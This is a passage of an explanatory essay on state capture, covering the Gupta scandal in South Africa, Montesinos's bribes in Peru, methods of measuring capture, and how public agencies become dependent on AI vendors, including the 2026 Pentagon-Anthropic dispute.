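Members of Parliament had a strong personal reason not to investigate. South Africans vote for party lists, and a member who leaves the party or is expelled from it loses their seat. An ANC member who pressed for an inquiry into the president would have risked their job. Concealment explains why nobody could convict the Guptas in 2013, but party discipline better explains why Parliament didn't ask questions.

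### The auditor, the journalists and the officials

Deloitte, Neotel's auditor, saw early signs of the laundering in the company's payments to Homix. In 2015 it questioned the payments and reported them to the auditors' regulator, as the law requires when an auditor finds a serious irregularity. Unlike a journalist, Deloitte could ask Neotel to show what Homix had done for the money. But it had no right to examine Homix's books, so it could not establish who was behind Homix.

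Journalists could follow a name from one company to another and compare events at several state companies. They had already been writing about the Guptas' business with the state for years. That July, the investigative unit amaBhungane reported the Neotel payments and kept looking for other contractors that had paid Homix. But reporters could not force anyone to answer, and they risked a libel suit if they printed something they could not document.

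Officials who had dealt with the family could describe what had happened in private. In March 2016 Mcebisi Jonas announced that the Guptas had offered him the finance ministry, and Maseko told his story the same month. The family denied both accounts. People still had to decide whom to believe, but two accounts from men with no obvious reason to coordinate were harder to dismiss than one.

Mosilo Mothepu, who had run a subsidiary of the private advisory firm Trillian, went to the Public Protector later that year. She said that Trillian's head, Eric Wood, had told her in October 2015 that Zuma was going to replace his finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene. Zuma dismissed Nene more than a month later. Wood denied telling her.

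### The banks

First National Bank, Absa, Standard Bank and Nedbank closed the accounts of the Guptas and their companies between February and September 2016, according to BusinessLIVE's *Gupta accounts* (2018). A bank can see a client's actual payments, even if the invoices misdescribe them. It can also act on less evidence than a prosecutor, because it only has to decide that a client is too risky to keep.

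DispatchLIVE's *Mosebenzi Zwane played active role in pressurising banks to reopen Gupta accounts* (2022) reports Sinton's explanation of why Standard Bank closed the Gupta accounts. The bank feared that it might be facilitating money laundering. It had considered suspicious transactions such as the purchase of the Optimum coal mine, press reports that the Guptas had offered people ministerial posts, and Absa's earlier decision to close its Gupta accounts. The four closures were therefore not independent findings, since Standard Bank relied partly on Absa's decision and partly on press reports that were available to everyone.

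BusinessTech's *Banks tell how government threatened banking licences after closing Gupta accounts* (2018) reports that the banks gave only general reasons for the closures at the time, such as damage to their reputation. The law forbids banks from revealing that they have reported a client's transactions as suspicious. This protects investigations, but in 2016 it also helped the Guptas present themselves as victims of a conspiracy.

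The cabinet set up a committee of ministers, which summoned the banks. Sinton testified that Mosebenzi Zwane, the minister of mineral resources, said he could get the law changed to stop banks from closing anyone's account. According to BusinessLIVE, Zwane also reminded Standard Bank that the government licensed banks. The threats did not work, and they probably hurt the family, since they showed how far a minister would go for one client.

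In October 2016 the finance minister, Pravin Gordhan, asked the High Court to declare that he had no power to intervene between the banks and the Guptas. He attached a list of 72 suspicious transactions, worth R6.8 billion, from the Financial Intelligence Centre, the state body that receives banks' reports of such transactions. Suspicious transactions are not necessarily crimes, but the public could now see that the banks had more than newspaper stories to rely on.

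### Phone records, emails and court orders

The Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, could combine evidence that other people held separately, because her office could demand documents, question witnesses under oath and obtain phone records. Her report in November 2016 showed that Molefe and Ajay Gupta had phoned each other 58 times between August 2015 and March 2016, while Eskom was helping a Gupta company to buy Optimum. The records also placed Molefe near the family's house 19 times. He suggested that he might have been visiting a shebeen, an informal bar, in the suburb, which is one of Johannesburg's richest. The phone records did not include what was said, so the report had stronger evidence of contact than of corruption.

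Emails leaked in mid-2017 supplied much of the missing evidence. They came from inside the Guptas' business and included contracts, spreadsheets, travel bookings and messages about payments. They could show what the people involved thought a payment was for, whereas an auditor saw one side of the payment and a bank saw the transfer. The emails linked the locomotive contracts to the companies in Dubai and Hong Kong, and brought KPMG, McKinsey, SAP and Bell Pottinger into the scandal.

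Stolen or leaked files can be faked, so the Commission had to establish where these had come from. It heard from Brian Currin, a lawyer for the two whistleblowers, who had obtained the data and had to leave the country for their safety. The emails also match bank records that investigators obtained separately, which is stronger evidence that they are real than anyone's word about their origin.

The courts could not search for evidence themselves, but they could force powerful people to comply with the law. In March 2016, in a case about public money spent on Zuma's private home at Nkandla, the Constitutional Court held that the Public Protector's remedies bind the government unless a court sets them aside. It also held that Parliament had failed in its duty to hold the president to account. The ruling gave legal force to Madonsela's later instruction that Zuma appoint a judicial inquiry.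 Zuma challenged the instruction, and the High Court ruled against him in December 2017. The resulting Commission could compare the emails with the accounts of the banks and state companies. Researchers have since asked whether procurement data could reveal such a network earlier.

### Peru's price list

In Peru during the 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief, ran the country in the name of its elected president, Alberto Fujimori. He controlled most of the news media and kept unusually good records of how he did it. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used the size of his bribes to compare the checks on the government's power, reasoning that he would pay most to remove the check he feared most.

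Montesinos made people sign receipts for their bribes and filmed many of the meetings, which gave him a hold over them and over Fujimori. McMillan and Zoido drew on some of those receipts, transcripts of 66 meetings, congressional inquiries and their own interviews. The bribe prices they report cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was trying to get Fujimori a third term.

| Who took the bribes | Typical monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
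|---|---|---|
| Judges on the higher courts | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 for a majority in Congress |
| Owners of the three largest bribed television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | More than $3 million for all channels |

Television took roughly 85 per cent of the combined total. The figure for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no payment data for 26 of them. But even if that figure were doubled, television would have cost far more than the courts and Congress together.

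They attribute the difference in bribes mainly to bargaining power. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos bought 12 opposition members who switched parties and five who stayed in their own parties as informants. He could ignore the other 52, so no single politician could ask for much. He likewise needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges. But a single independent popular channel could broadcast what the others were hiding, so he needed every popular channel, and each owner could demand more.

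Television also mattered because a broadcast reaches millions of people at once, and each viewer knows that others have seen it. Without that knowledge, citizens who suspect their government may stay at home because they doubt that others will protest.

McMillan and Zoido argue that controlling the media was valuable to Montesinos even without control of the judiciary, and that controlling both was worth more. They also argue that controlling the judiciary was worth nothing to him if the media were free.

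The prices show that television was the most expensive check to buy, but they are weaker evidence that it was the most important one, because the size of a bribe also depends on what else the buyer can do to the seller. By 1997, 73 per cent of judges held only provisional posts and the government could dismiss them, so a judge who refused money could lose his job. Montesinos controlled the army largely through promotions, and by 2000 his appointees held all 17 of its top posts. Measured by bribes, the army would hardly count as a check, yet he could not have ruled if it had opposed him.

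Montesinos could also misjudge a threat. He did not bribe Channel N, a small cable station, either because it had only tens of thousands of subscribers or because its owners would not sell. In September 2000 two opposition congressmen obtained a video of him paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the video from his office. Channel N showed it repeatedly, activists put up large screens in the streets, and the bigger channels gave in and broadcast it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

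South Africa is a difficult case for the idea that a free press is the decisive check. Its main newspapers and broadcasters were much freer than Peru's. Montesinos had to spend heavily on other people's channels, whereas the Guptas' own newspaper brought them public money. Despite the freer press, Zuma stayed in office for almost seven years after the allegations first reached Parliament. Peruvian newspapers had also accused Montesinos of corruption for years without bringing him down. The Kouri video was more damaging because viewers could watch the bribe. The Gupta emails had a similar advantage over earlier reporting because readers could see the evidence for themselves.

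Even good evidence was not always enough to remove a leader. McMillan and Zoido point to Ukraine, where secret recordings released in 2000 captured President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands of people protested, but he stayed in power. Fujimori was weaker when the video appeared, because the economy had slowed and he had just won an election that was widely seen as rigged. The Gupta emails came out about six months before the ANC was due to choose a new leader, so Zuma's rivals in the party could use them in that contest.

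## Measuring state capture

The evidence on the Gupta enterprise came mainly from audits, leaked emails and sworn testimony, and took years to assemble. Researchers have looked for quicker methods that work across many cases. They have surveyed firms, searched contracts for suspicious patterns, compared the profits of politically connected companies and combined existing country ratings into an index. *State Capture Analysis* (2019), a World Bank review of such methods, found plenty of qualitative evidence that public and private actors abuse regulations, but little quantitative evidence of this abuse or its economic cost.

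### Asking firms whether laws were for sale

The 1999 survey behind *Seize the state, seize the day* was the first attempt to measure capture across countries. Interviewers met owners or managers in person, at 125 to 150 firms in most countries and 550 in Russia, according to *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*. They asked whether practices such as the sale of parliamentary votes had affected the firm. The researchers calculated each country's capture index by averaging the shares of firms that said each practice had affected them.

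To identify the captors, interviewers also asked managers how often "firms like yours" had to make unofficial payments to influence the content of new laws, decrees or regulations. The wording let managers report bribery without admitting that their own firms had paid bribes. Hellman and colleagues classed a firm as a captor if its manager answered "sometimes" or more often.

*Intervention, corruption and capture* (Hellman and Schankerman, 2000) uses the same survey to measure how many firms capture affects and how few are responsible for it. Pervasiveness is the share of all firms significantly affected by the sale of laws or decrees. Concentration is one minus the share of those affected firms that are captors, meaning that they pay for laws themselves. If 45 of 150 firms report an effect and nine of the 45 are captors, pervasiveness is 45 ÷ 150, or 0.30, and concentration is 1 − 9/45,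 or 0.80. Concentration matters because influence does less damage when many firms have a similar amount of it.

More than 30 per cent of firms in Azerbaijan, Moldova, Russia and Ukraine reported a significant effect from state capture, compared with fewer than 10 per cent in Armenia, Belarus, Hungary, Slovenia and Uzbekistan. Hellman and Schankerman classed ten of their 20 countries as high-capture and found no relationship in that group between privatisation and the quality of governance, as local managers rated it. In the other ten, countries that had privatised more state firms tended to have better governance.

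Hellman and Kaufmann report that in high-capture countries, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms. Their property rights were also more than five times as likely to have become more secure. But overall, firms in high-capture countries grew less than half as fast as firms in low-capture countries. Hellman and colleagues estimate the loss at about ten percentage points of growth over three years. A firm in a high-capture country therefore had good reason to pay, even though firms as a group would probably have done better if none could.

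These are correlations, and ambitious firms might both grow quickly and bribe officials. But in low-capture countries captor firms had few advantages over their competitors, which is hard to explain if ambition alone made them grow. Bad government may also lead to capture rather than result from it, a possibility that Hellman and Schankerman acknowledge and that is harder to rule out.

The survey's biggest weakness is that its questions could not detect a ruler who had captured the state from within. Belarus and Uzbekistan came out among the least captured countries, even though both had authoritarian presidents, because they had so little private business that few firms were in a position to buy laws. Hellman and colleagues therefore repeated some of their calculations without the two countries. The results also depend on managers' willingness to talk about bribery, which may vary by country.

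### Suspicious contracts in Hungary

Researchers can use contract records without relying on reluctant witnesses. In *From corruption to state capture* (2016), Fazekas and Tóth used announcements of public contracts in Hungary from 2009 to 2012. According to Kaufmann, they built a Corruption Risk Index, which estimates the likelihood of corruption in each tender from warning signs such as a very short deadline for bids. A short deadline favours a bidder who knew about the tender in advance, as Bain did at SARS.

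A high average risk could mean that many officials are taking bribes independently. Fazekas and Tóth therefore looked at who was trading with whom. They treated densely connected clusters of high-risk organisations as the captured part of the state.

Two imaginary provinces, Northland and Southland, illustrate why the connections matter. Each has six public bodies that award two contracts apiece. A contract's score is the fraction of three warning signs it has (a deadline of under a week, a single bidder and no open call for bids). In each province, four contracts have all three signs and score 1, while the other eight have none and score 0.

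| Invented figures | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk score | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Public bodies that awarded the four risky contracts | 4 | 2 |
| Suppliers that won them | 4 | 2 |
| Pairs of these bodies and suppliers with a risky contract between them | 4 of 16 | 4 of 4 |

Northland and Southland have identical averages. In Northland, each risky contract involved a different public body and a different supplier, which suggests four separate corrupt deals. In Southland, two suppliers each won risky contracts from the same two public bodies. Someone who controlled appointments at both bodies could produce that pattern.

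A small market could also produce such a cluster. If only two companies in the country build water pumps, every water utility will buy from them, often without much competition. An investigator would have to compare the cluster with similar purchases elsewhere, and would still not know from the contracts alone who was behind it. The method also misses capture that does not involve procurement, such as a tax law written for one company.

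Its main advantage is speed. Public bodies announce contracts throughout the year, so an analyst can update the scores without waiting for a survey or a court case. Fazekas and two colleagues applied a similar approach to Bulgaria in 2023.

### The Ben Ali family's companies in Tunisia

After a revolution drove out Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, in 2011, the state confiscated his family's companies. This gave researchers a list of firms with confirmed political connections. Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora (2017) matched 220 of them with tax records of output and profits, as Kaufmann recounts. They also examined how the family's business interests related to entry regulation, the rules on who may start a business in an industry, over roughly the last 15 years of Ben Ali's rule.

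The family's companies might have made high profits because they were well run, or because officials kept competitors away. Comparing industries with and without entry restrictions helps to tell these explanations apart. Good management should have helped the companies in open industries too, so an advantage found mainly in restricted industries would point to the rules. Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora concluded that capture had taken place and had benefited the family's firms.

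Tax records are better evidence of who gained than managers' opinions. But the family could have bought into industries that were already restricted, and so profited from rules it hadn't shaped. Researchers need to know whether the rules changed after the family arrived. A larger problem with the method is that the list of companies became available only after the captor had lost power.

Other researchers have identified politically connected companies without relying on a revolution to expose them. Mara Faccio compiled data on more than 20,000 listed companies in 47 countries. She counted a company as connected if a top officer or large shareholder was a head of state, a minister or a member of parliament, or was closely related to a top politician or party. With two colleagues, she found that governments were more likely to bail out connected companies, and that the connected companies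 they rescued then performed worse than other rescued companies.

Raymond Fisman studied share prices in Indonesia during the last years of President Suharto's rule. When rumours spread that Suharto was ill, companies close to him lost value, which suggests that investors thought much of their worth depended on him. This method can estimate the value of a political connection while the ruler is still in power, but only for companies whose shares trade publicly.

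### An index for 172 countries

Kaufmann wanted a measure that covered most of the world and could be updated regularly. His State Capture Index covers 1996 to 2022 and combines 19 variables from existing datasets. Many of the variables come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a large research project that relies heavily on ratings by country experts.

| Component | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
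| Rule of law | Corruption in the legislature, courts, executive and media, and a lack of independence in the highest court | V-Dem |
| Politics and policy | The political power of the rich, secret campaign donations, vote buying, spending on favoured groups, and how far leaders justify their policies and consult others | V-Dem |
| Enabling environment | Four of the Worldwide Governance Indicators, and the shares of income and wealth held by the richest 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent | World Bank and World Inequality Database |

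Kaufmann averages the data over three-year periods and ranks the countries from 0 (least captured) to 100 on each of the three components. A country's score is the average of its ranks. Economic inequality makes up half of the third component, so it accounts for roughly a sixth of the total.

To check whether the index adds anything to older measures, Kaufmann compared it with the World Bank's corruption indicator for 2020 to 2022. The two differed by at least ten points for 78 countries. The scores of 61 countries on his own index had changed by at least ten points since the late 1990s. He advises readers to ignore differences smaller than about five to eight points.

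Hungary was among the least captured countries in 1999, when few of its firms reported capture. Its score on Kaufmann's index has risen substantially since then, so it has evidently lost that position despite being in the European Union.

### Capture in rich countries

Rich countries look worse on Kaufmann's index than on the usual corruption measures. Kaufmann says the gap is particularly wide in the United States, Britain, Chile and Hungary. The American score rose considerably after 1996, climbing sharply from 2017 and falling partway back after President Trump's first term. Kaufmann's explanation is that open bribery is risky where courts work well, so powerful people there prefer to get the law changed.

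Part of the difference may arise because the corruption measure is a single rank while the capture score averages three, and an average is usually less extreme than a single rank. A country that ranks 3 on corruption and 3, 3 and 18 on the components of the index would score 8 for capture. Rich countries are mostly near the bottom of the corruption scale, so averaging tends to raise their capture scores and lower those of very corrupt countries. This could explain some of the general pattern, but probably not a gap as wide as the American one.

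The index's treatment of inequality is also open to dispute. The New South Institute's *Preventing State Capture in South Africa and beyond* (2025) reports Kaufmann's view that extreme concentration of wealth makes capture possible. He is probably right that billionaires can buy influence more easily than other people. But the index also raises the capture scores of countries that are very unequal for other reasons, such as their history of land ownership.

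The comparison with corruption is also imperfect, because the two measures overlap. Corruption Watch's *A sad story of stagnating good governance* notes that the World Bank's definition of its corruption indicator includes "capture" of the state by elites. The indicator is also one of the inputs to Kaufmann's index. This overlap should make the two measures more alike, so it cannot explain why they differ.

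The index has attracted more attention recently. The Economist used it in *State capture is a growing threat. Reversing it is hard* (2025), reporting a score of 90 for Russia and a deterioration in China. It also pointed out that a snapshot every three years misses a lot. In his June 2025 lecture *From Corruption to Governance to the 'Elephant in the Room'*, Kaufmann still described the index as preliminary, and his charts ended in 2022.

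### Do perceptions lag behind events?

Much of the index depends on what experts and businesspeople believe, and they may not learn about capture until long after it has happened. South Africa's record suggests this is a serious problem. The Economist, using Kaufmann's index, judged that capture there was worst under Zuma. The World Bank's annual corruption indicator fits that judgment less well.

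According to Corruption Watch's *Control of corruption must be achieved for democracy to succeed*, South Africa's percentile rank on that indicator fell from 69.7 to 61.7 in 2007, two years before Zuma became president. A higher rank means less corruption. The rank fell further during his presidency but did not drop below 50 until 2022, four years after he resigned. Ismail gives a rank of 46 for 2023.

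Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index follows a similar course. South Africa reached its lowest score, 41 out of 100, in the 2023 edition. *SA's anti-corruption needle stalled* (Singh, 2026) reports the same score in 2024 and in the latest edition.

Afrobarometer's *South Africans see corruption worsening during President Ramaphosa's tenure* found that the public also thought corruption was getting worse after Zuma had gone. The Commission was hearing evidence on the Gupta years for much of that time, so people may have been reacting to old crimes they had only just heard about. Exposing corruption can make a country look more corrupt even when it is doing more to address the problem.

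Defenders of perception data can reply that the late scores may be partly right. The Guptas' departure did not remove every corrupt network, and damaged institutions take years to recover. Firm surveys are also less vulnerable to this objection than expert ratings, because managers report their own experience. Kaufmann bases his case for the index as an early warning on trends. For years, South Africa was the kind of country where he thinks the index is most useful, one in the middle of the scale and getting worse.

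But the trend may not have been clear at the time. Kaufmann used V-Dem data released in 2023, after the Commission had published its report. An expert who rates the South Africa of 2013 after reading that report may well be harsher than one who rated it in 2014. To test the index as a warning system, researchers would have to use the ratings that existed at the time.

### Scoring influence that breaks no law

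Lawful influence poses a different problem, because there may be no bribe for a manager to report and no irregular contract for an analyst to find. One solution is to ask about influence directly. In the 2002 round of the transition survey, managers rated the influence on recent laws of people with close ties to political leaders, and that of their own business association. Hellman and Kaufmann called the difference between the two ratings "crony bias", which a firm could report without alleging any payment.

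A 2004 survey of firms in 104 countries extended the study of capture beyond the former communist world. Hellman and Kaufmann report that many rich countries had little ordinary bribery but a high level of capture, some of it more or less legal. The survey supports Kaufmann's later finding on advanced economies, which used a different kind of data, although managers' opinions about who influences the law may partly reflect news coverage.

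Slinko, Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev (2005) measured capture using Russian regional laws and regulations from 1992 to 2000 that gave particular firms special treatment. For each region, they calculated the share of this treatment that went to the five most favoured firms. If a region granted 50 privileges and those five firms received 40, their share would be 80 per cent. They found that favoured firms performed better, while capture hurt firms without political power, small businesses and tax collection.

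This is probably the most convincing way to score lawful capture, because anyone can read the laws and see who benefits. The method does not show who wrote the laws, and a regional government may have a good reason to help the region's largest employer. It would also miss a law that formally applies to everyone but benefits only one company in practice.

All these methods detect unequal influence better than they detect control. A company can have far more access to ministers than its competitors and still lose the decisions it cares about most. Kaufmann himself warns that if scholars extend the concept without limit, nobody will be able to say what would count as the absence of capture.

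### Warning signs in South Africa before 2016

Kaufmann's index did not exist before 2016. If someone had been calculating it earlier, the last complete three-year period before Transnet signed the contracts for 1,064 locomotives and Moyane took over SARS would have been 2011 to 2013. The result would have been a single national score, without separate information about Transnet.

A survey of firms would have needed different questions to capture the Gupta case, because the 1999 survey's measure concentrated on the sale of laws, decrees and court decisions, and the Gupta enterprise mostly wanted appointments and contracts. Bidders such as Neotel could have said a lot about what firms had to pay to win a Transnet contract, but a random sample of 150 South African firms would probably have included very few of them. The World Economic Forum's global survey of firms included some questions on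 state capture in the early 2000s but later dropped them.

Contract data was more likely to reveal state capture. By the end of 2014, Transnet had bought from China South Rail without a tender and reversed its award to Neotel in favour of T-Systems. Eskom also kept extending its contract with T-Systems instead of completing a new tender. An analyst with all these records would have had good reason to look more closely at Transnet's procurement.

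A dataset built from tender announcements, like the Hungarian one, might have missed purchases made without a tender. It would also have shown only the official suppliers. Homix received its money from Neotel rather than Transnet, and Eskom paid Trillian, which had no contract of its own. An alert based on contracts would have flagged T-Systems and China South Rail, but investigators would still have had to find their links to the Guptas.

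Ownership records could have produced a more specific lead. In 2013 Iqbal Sharma declared his directorship of Elgasolve, the company that linked him and Salim Essa to the Transnet contractor VR Laser. Anyone who compared the business interests of Transnet's directors with its list of suppliers could have found the conflict three years before the Public Protector's report.

The comparison would have had to include more than politicians. Faccio's definition would have covered any company in which Duduzane Zuma was a large shareholder, because he was the president's son. The Gupta brothers and Essa held no political office, so a researcher would have needed evidence of how close they were to the president, which a company register does not show. Companies held in a relative's name, such as Zestilor, which belonged to Essa's wife, are harder to match, and letterbox companies such as Homix are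 harder still.

A statistical warning would also have needed someone to act on it. Parliament had failed to act on allegations about the Guptas for years, so the ANC majority would probably not have investigated its own president because of a risk score for Transnet. The score would have been more useful to people who were already investigating, such as Neotel's auditor or the journalists at amaBhungane, who had to find the pattern one company at a time.

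## How public agencies come to depend on AI vendors

A public agency can become dependent on an AI vendor without any corruption. It accepts a cheap trial, its staff start using the product every day, and other software comes to rely on it. People who could do the work without the product leave or lose practice. By the time the contract ends, switching vendors would cost so much that the agency renews on the vendor's terms. Transnet ended up in a similar position with T-Systems after disposing of its own data centre.

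### The one-dollar offers

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the US federal government, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would supply their AI tools for $1 per agency. Google soon followed at 47 cents per agency, and xAI at 42 cents. At these prices an agency has little reason to compare products or ask what the service will cost in three years.

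Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, objected that the government could come to rely on a few companies whenever a system failed or leaked data. She added that these companies, unlike agencies, do not have to answer public records requests, and she described government operations as captured by the tech industry. But she was writing in the month of the announcement, before anyone could know how agencies would use the tools. Her argument supports the claim that agencies risk becoming dependent, but not the claim that they have been captured.

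The price after the introductory period is better evidence of dependence than the introductory price. OpenAI's offer was for one year, and an agency that paid much more afterward without considering rivals would probably be locked in, or at least very comfortable with the vendor. Anthropic's offer never had an ordinary renewal, because President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products about six months after the GSA announced the offer. Cheap offers from competitors, such as xAI's, which runs until March 2027, also limit what any one vendor can charge while they last.

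Palantir, an American data-analysis company, began working on Covid-19 data for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in March 2020 for £1. It received a two-year contract for £23.5 million that December, and in November 2023 a group of companies it led won a seven-year contract worth about £330 million. By then the work had grown greatly, and the NHS put the last contract out to tender, so the higher price is not evidence of overcharging. But Palantir had over three years' experience with NHS data, which gave it an advantage over other bidders.

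### Daily use and lost expertise

In many government uses of AI, the vendor is easy to replace. Edwards mentions a State Department chatbot that helps staff draft emails and translate documents. Another company's chatbot could do the same job after a few hours of retraining.

Habits can still form quickly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a US official who turns away staff if they have not run their work through AI at least once. A second official complained that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, could not connect to an email inbox or run AI agents. These gaps limit what the official can do, but they also limit lock-in, because an agency can replace a separate chat window much more easily than a system that reads its email and updates its records.

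An agency may also depend on a vendor with which it has no contract. Goodwin and Salem (2026) report in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon had all built Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into products that agencies used across the federal government. Microsoft and Amazon also offer other companies' models, so an agency may be able to switch models without leaving either supplier. Goodwin and Salem also worry about software that programmers wrote with Anthropic's coding tool, because nobody can reliably identify it afterwards. But an agency can keep running a finished program after it stops paying Anthropic, so having such software does not make the agency dependent on Anthropic in the long term.

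Lost expertise is harder to recover. Edwards cites research finding that federal workers often had to correct AI's mistakes on top of their normal duties, so AI does not necessarily make experts redundant at first. But agencies may lose them for other reasons. In March 2025 the GSA closed 18F, a team of about 90 people who helped agencies build and buy software. The same month, the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that about half of the digital and data posts the civil service advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled. Without such staff, an agency may have to rely on the vendor to judge whether an AI product works well.

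### When staying is cheaper than leaving

Lock-in can be written as a simple condition. Let *p* be the current vendor's annual price, *q* a rival's annual price for an equally good service, *T* the length of the new contract in years, and *S* the one-off cost of switching. The agency stays as long as

(*p* − *q*) × *T* < *S*

The price premium is the extra amount an agency pays by staying with its AI vendor, and it can be compared with the cost of switching. Besides the usual costs of moving data and retraining staff, an agency that switches has to pay to test the new model on its own work, because two models can answer the same request differently.

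Suppose a benefits office uses AI to sort letters from the public. A rival would charge £2 million a year for three years, and switching would cost £3 million. The current vendor can charge up to £3 million a year before the office saves money by leaving. If the staff who understood the sorting process have left, the office has to hire consultants, which raises the cost of switching to £6 million.

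| Invented figures | Cost of switching | Highest annual price before leaving pays |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff still there | £3 million | £3 million |
| Experienced staff gone | £6 million | £4 million |
| Experienced staff gone, rival's first year free | £4 million | £3.33 million |

Losing its experts therefore costs the office up to £1 million a year in higher fees, even if the vendor's product has not improved. The last row shows that near-free offers can also weaken lock-in, because a rival can use them to cover part of the cost of switching. Their effect depends on whether the agency is signing its first AI contract or leaving an existing one.

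The condition assumes that the office knows all four numbers, but the current vendor may know the cost of leaving better than the office does.

### Palantir's larger contracts

In August 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts into a single agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Army does not have to spend the full amount, and it expected discounts for buying in bulk. But with a single agreement, a dispute over price or terms could affect many more of the Army's systems at once.

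In December 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence gave Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without competition, more than three times the value of the one it had signed in 2022. The lack of competition is more worrying than the higher price, because the ministry had no rival bids to check the price against. The higher price alone does not prove that the ministry was locked in, since it may well have been buying more.

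British official inquiries suggest these problems are not isolated. In January 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, found that departments were short of people skilled in dealing with large technology suppliers. AI services usually run on cloud providers' computers, and later that year the competition regulator reported that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched cloud provider annually. That figure includes private businesses, and some customers may be satisfied, but the regulator also blamed technical obstacles and charges for moving data out.

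### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 tested whether a very large customer could leave an AI vendor. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Claude was part of Maven, a Palantir system that analyses intelligence and ranks targets. Vincent reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model".

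Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. A Pentagon memorandum of 9 January 2026 required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept this requirement, and the company refused the day before.

Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He wrote that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports.

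The government argued that a military cannot rely on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Michael cited Anthropic's ability to alter the model and its safeguards. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael said the questions raised concerns that the company might disable its software.

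Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet be used safely in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. It said it had no remote "kill switch" and suggested that the episode over the Venezuelan operation was a misunderstanding. It also claimed that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety.

The government had good reason to worry about relying on a single supplier that could veto some uses, but it could have bought another company's model without calling Anthropic a security threat. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, who noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating it a threat. She found this inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. It is much more consistent with the Pentagon wanting the product on different terms.

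### Seven months to replace Claude

OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the ban, but replacing Claude took much longer. Claude remained a key part of the American campaign in Iran even though the Pentagon had just labelled its supplier, Anthropic, a risk to national security, according to sources cited in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other models.

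The Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by early September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon missed its target because Claude was built into several systems. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, just over seven months after the ban.

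This is strong evidence of dependence, but also evidence that a determined customer can end it. The Pentagon had a huge budget, orders from the president and several rival companies eager to replace Anthropic. A city government that wanted to replace its benefits software would have none of these advantages. Michael also said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT models. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to present the change as a success.

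The Pentagon also replaced only part of what it depended on. Maven's users moved to other AI models but kept Palantir's system, which connects a model to military data. Palantir could change the model without rebuilding everything around it, which probably made Claude easier to replace, but replacing Palantir itself would be harder.

The ban softened outside the Pentagon. Goodwin and Salem, writing in July, report that the administration was now permitting continued federal use of Anthropic's products. They suggest that both this and the six-month phase-out cast doubt on the security rationale. The phase-out could equally mean that the government believed in the risk but could not stop using the products any faster, which would fit their own argument about dependence. The administration may also have been partly forced to soften the ban, because Lin had temporarily blocked the measures in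 March.

The government's lawyers narrowed Hegseth's order too. They told Lin's court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Under the designation before that court, a contractor could even use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a military system.

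### Conflicting court rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Judge Lin set one aside on 27 August 2026, saying that national security is not a "blank check" for retaliating against critics. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but not to use a contract dispute to make other agencies and contractors cut ties with the company.

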